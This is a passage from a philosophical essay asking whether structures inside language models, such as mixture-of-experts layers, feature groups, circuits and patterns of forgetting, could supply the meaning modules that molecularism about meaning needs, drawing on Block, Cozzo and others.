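So clusters keep meanings stable only when combined with a rule for ignoring small changes. A holist can use such a rule too, and Jackman's moderate holist, who holds that many patterns of use can yield the same meaning, already does. The clusters therefore only make the threshold easier to choose, because it can go anywhere in the wide gap between 0.1 and 1.

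### Looking for clusters in a network

Philosophers have had a similar problem saying which causes and effects define a mental state. In Block's example, one person in pain says "damn" and another says "darn", which presumably doesn't make their pains different in kind. Nobody has managed to list the ones that do matter, and William Lycan and Georges Rey expect empirical psychology to settle the question. For a language model, one might hope that the network has parts that correspond to clusters of meanings. Links within a part would then count as strong, and links between parts as weak.

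The most visible parts are those that engineers build in. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Nothing in the design requires each expert to handle one subject, such as farming or law, though the name suggests it. The router chooses experts based on a token's current vector, so it can send "cow" to different experts in different sentences. Engineers also usually try to spread tokens about evenly across the experts. If 40% of the training text were about medicine, and each of ten experts had to handle a tenth of the tokens, medicine would need at least four of them. All the experts read and change the same vectors, so one expert's output can affect what the others do in later layers.

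Researchers can also look for groups of features that tend to be active together. But features for cows and barns will often be active together just because many texts mention both. The groups also depend on the tool used to find the features. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations often find different features, so two researchers could find different groups in the same model.

Circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, are easier to test. In Oh and Demberg's experiment with swapped boxes, a small share of a model's attention heads was enough to produce most of the right answers. But this circuit tracks rabbits, socks and toys alike, so it corresponds to a kind of task rather than a cluster of words. A molecularist might want a circuit of this sort for logical words. Block mentions Christopher Peacocke's idea that some inferences are "primitively compelling",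 such as the one from "p and q" to "p". This inference is the same whatever "p" and "q" are about. A circuit that performed it everywhere would therefore be a plausible basis for the meaning of "and", but it is much less clear what a circuit for "cow" would be.

Researchers should also be able to remove or alter a module without disturbing the rest. They have had some success with small sets of directions, such as those Marks and colleagues switched off to make a classifier rely less on gender. This shows that a researcher can target one disposition. To show that the removal disturbed nothing else, she would also have to check a wide range of inferences that she didn't intend to change.

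Training a model on new facts often makes it forget some of what it had already learned. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, training on invented places with realistic names caused far more forgetting than training on places named with codes, which suggests that items with similar vectors share a region of the network.

### Why a module need not be a meaning

Even a clean module wouldn't necessarily contain the inferences that fix meanings. "Bergadena", one of the realistic names, interfered with the model's knowledge of real cities such as Milan, but nothing about Milan follows from where Bergadena is. Causal connections can also be missing where a molecularist would expect them. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" implies "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's child" if any inference holds by meaning alone, yet models trained on a fact in one direction often can't produce it in the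 other.

Frequency is another reason for caution. A model learns strong connections from what people often write. People write that cows give milk more often than that cows are animals, because every reader already knows that cows are animals. A module based on such connections might well include "milk" and leave out "animal".

Cozzo, in *Does epistemological holism lead to meaning-holism?*, distinguishes what a speaker must associate with a word to understand it from all the ways she uses it to find things out. The two overlap, because someone who had no idea how to use a word in reasoning wouldn't understand it, but they aren't the same. For example, experts infer the age of some prehistoric monuments in France from levels of radioactivity, relying on a lot of physics and even botany. A tourist who knows none of this can still understand the word "monument". In a model trained mainly on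 archaeology journals, "monument" and "radioactivity" might be closely connected, but that would be no reason to think that the model and the tourist mean different things by "monument".

Cozzo also points out that two people can talk about strawberries even if one of them doesn't understand "hairdryer". A network with separate modules for fruit and for household appliances might help to explain why learning about one doesn't affect the other. But the molecularist also has to distinguish between inferences within the fruit module, such as the inference from "strawberry" to "fruit" and the inference from "strawberry" to "goes well with cream". Removing the whole module would remove both inferences. Removing only the one about cream would show that the network stores the two separately, but a researcher would still need something like Devitt's criterion to say which of them belongs to the meaning.
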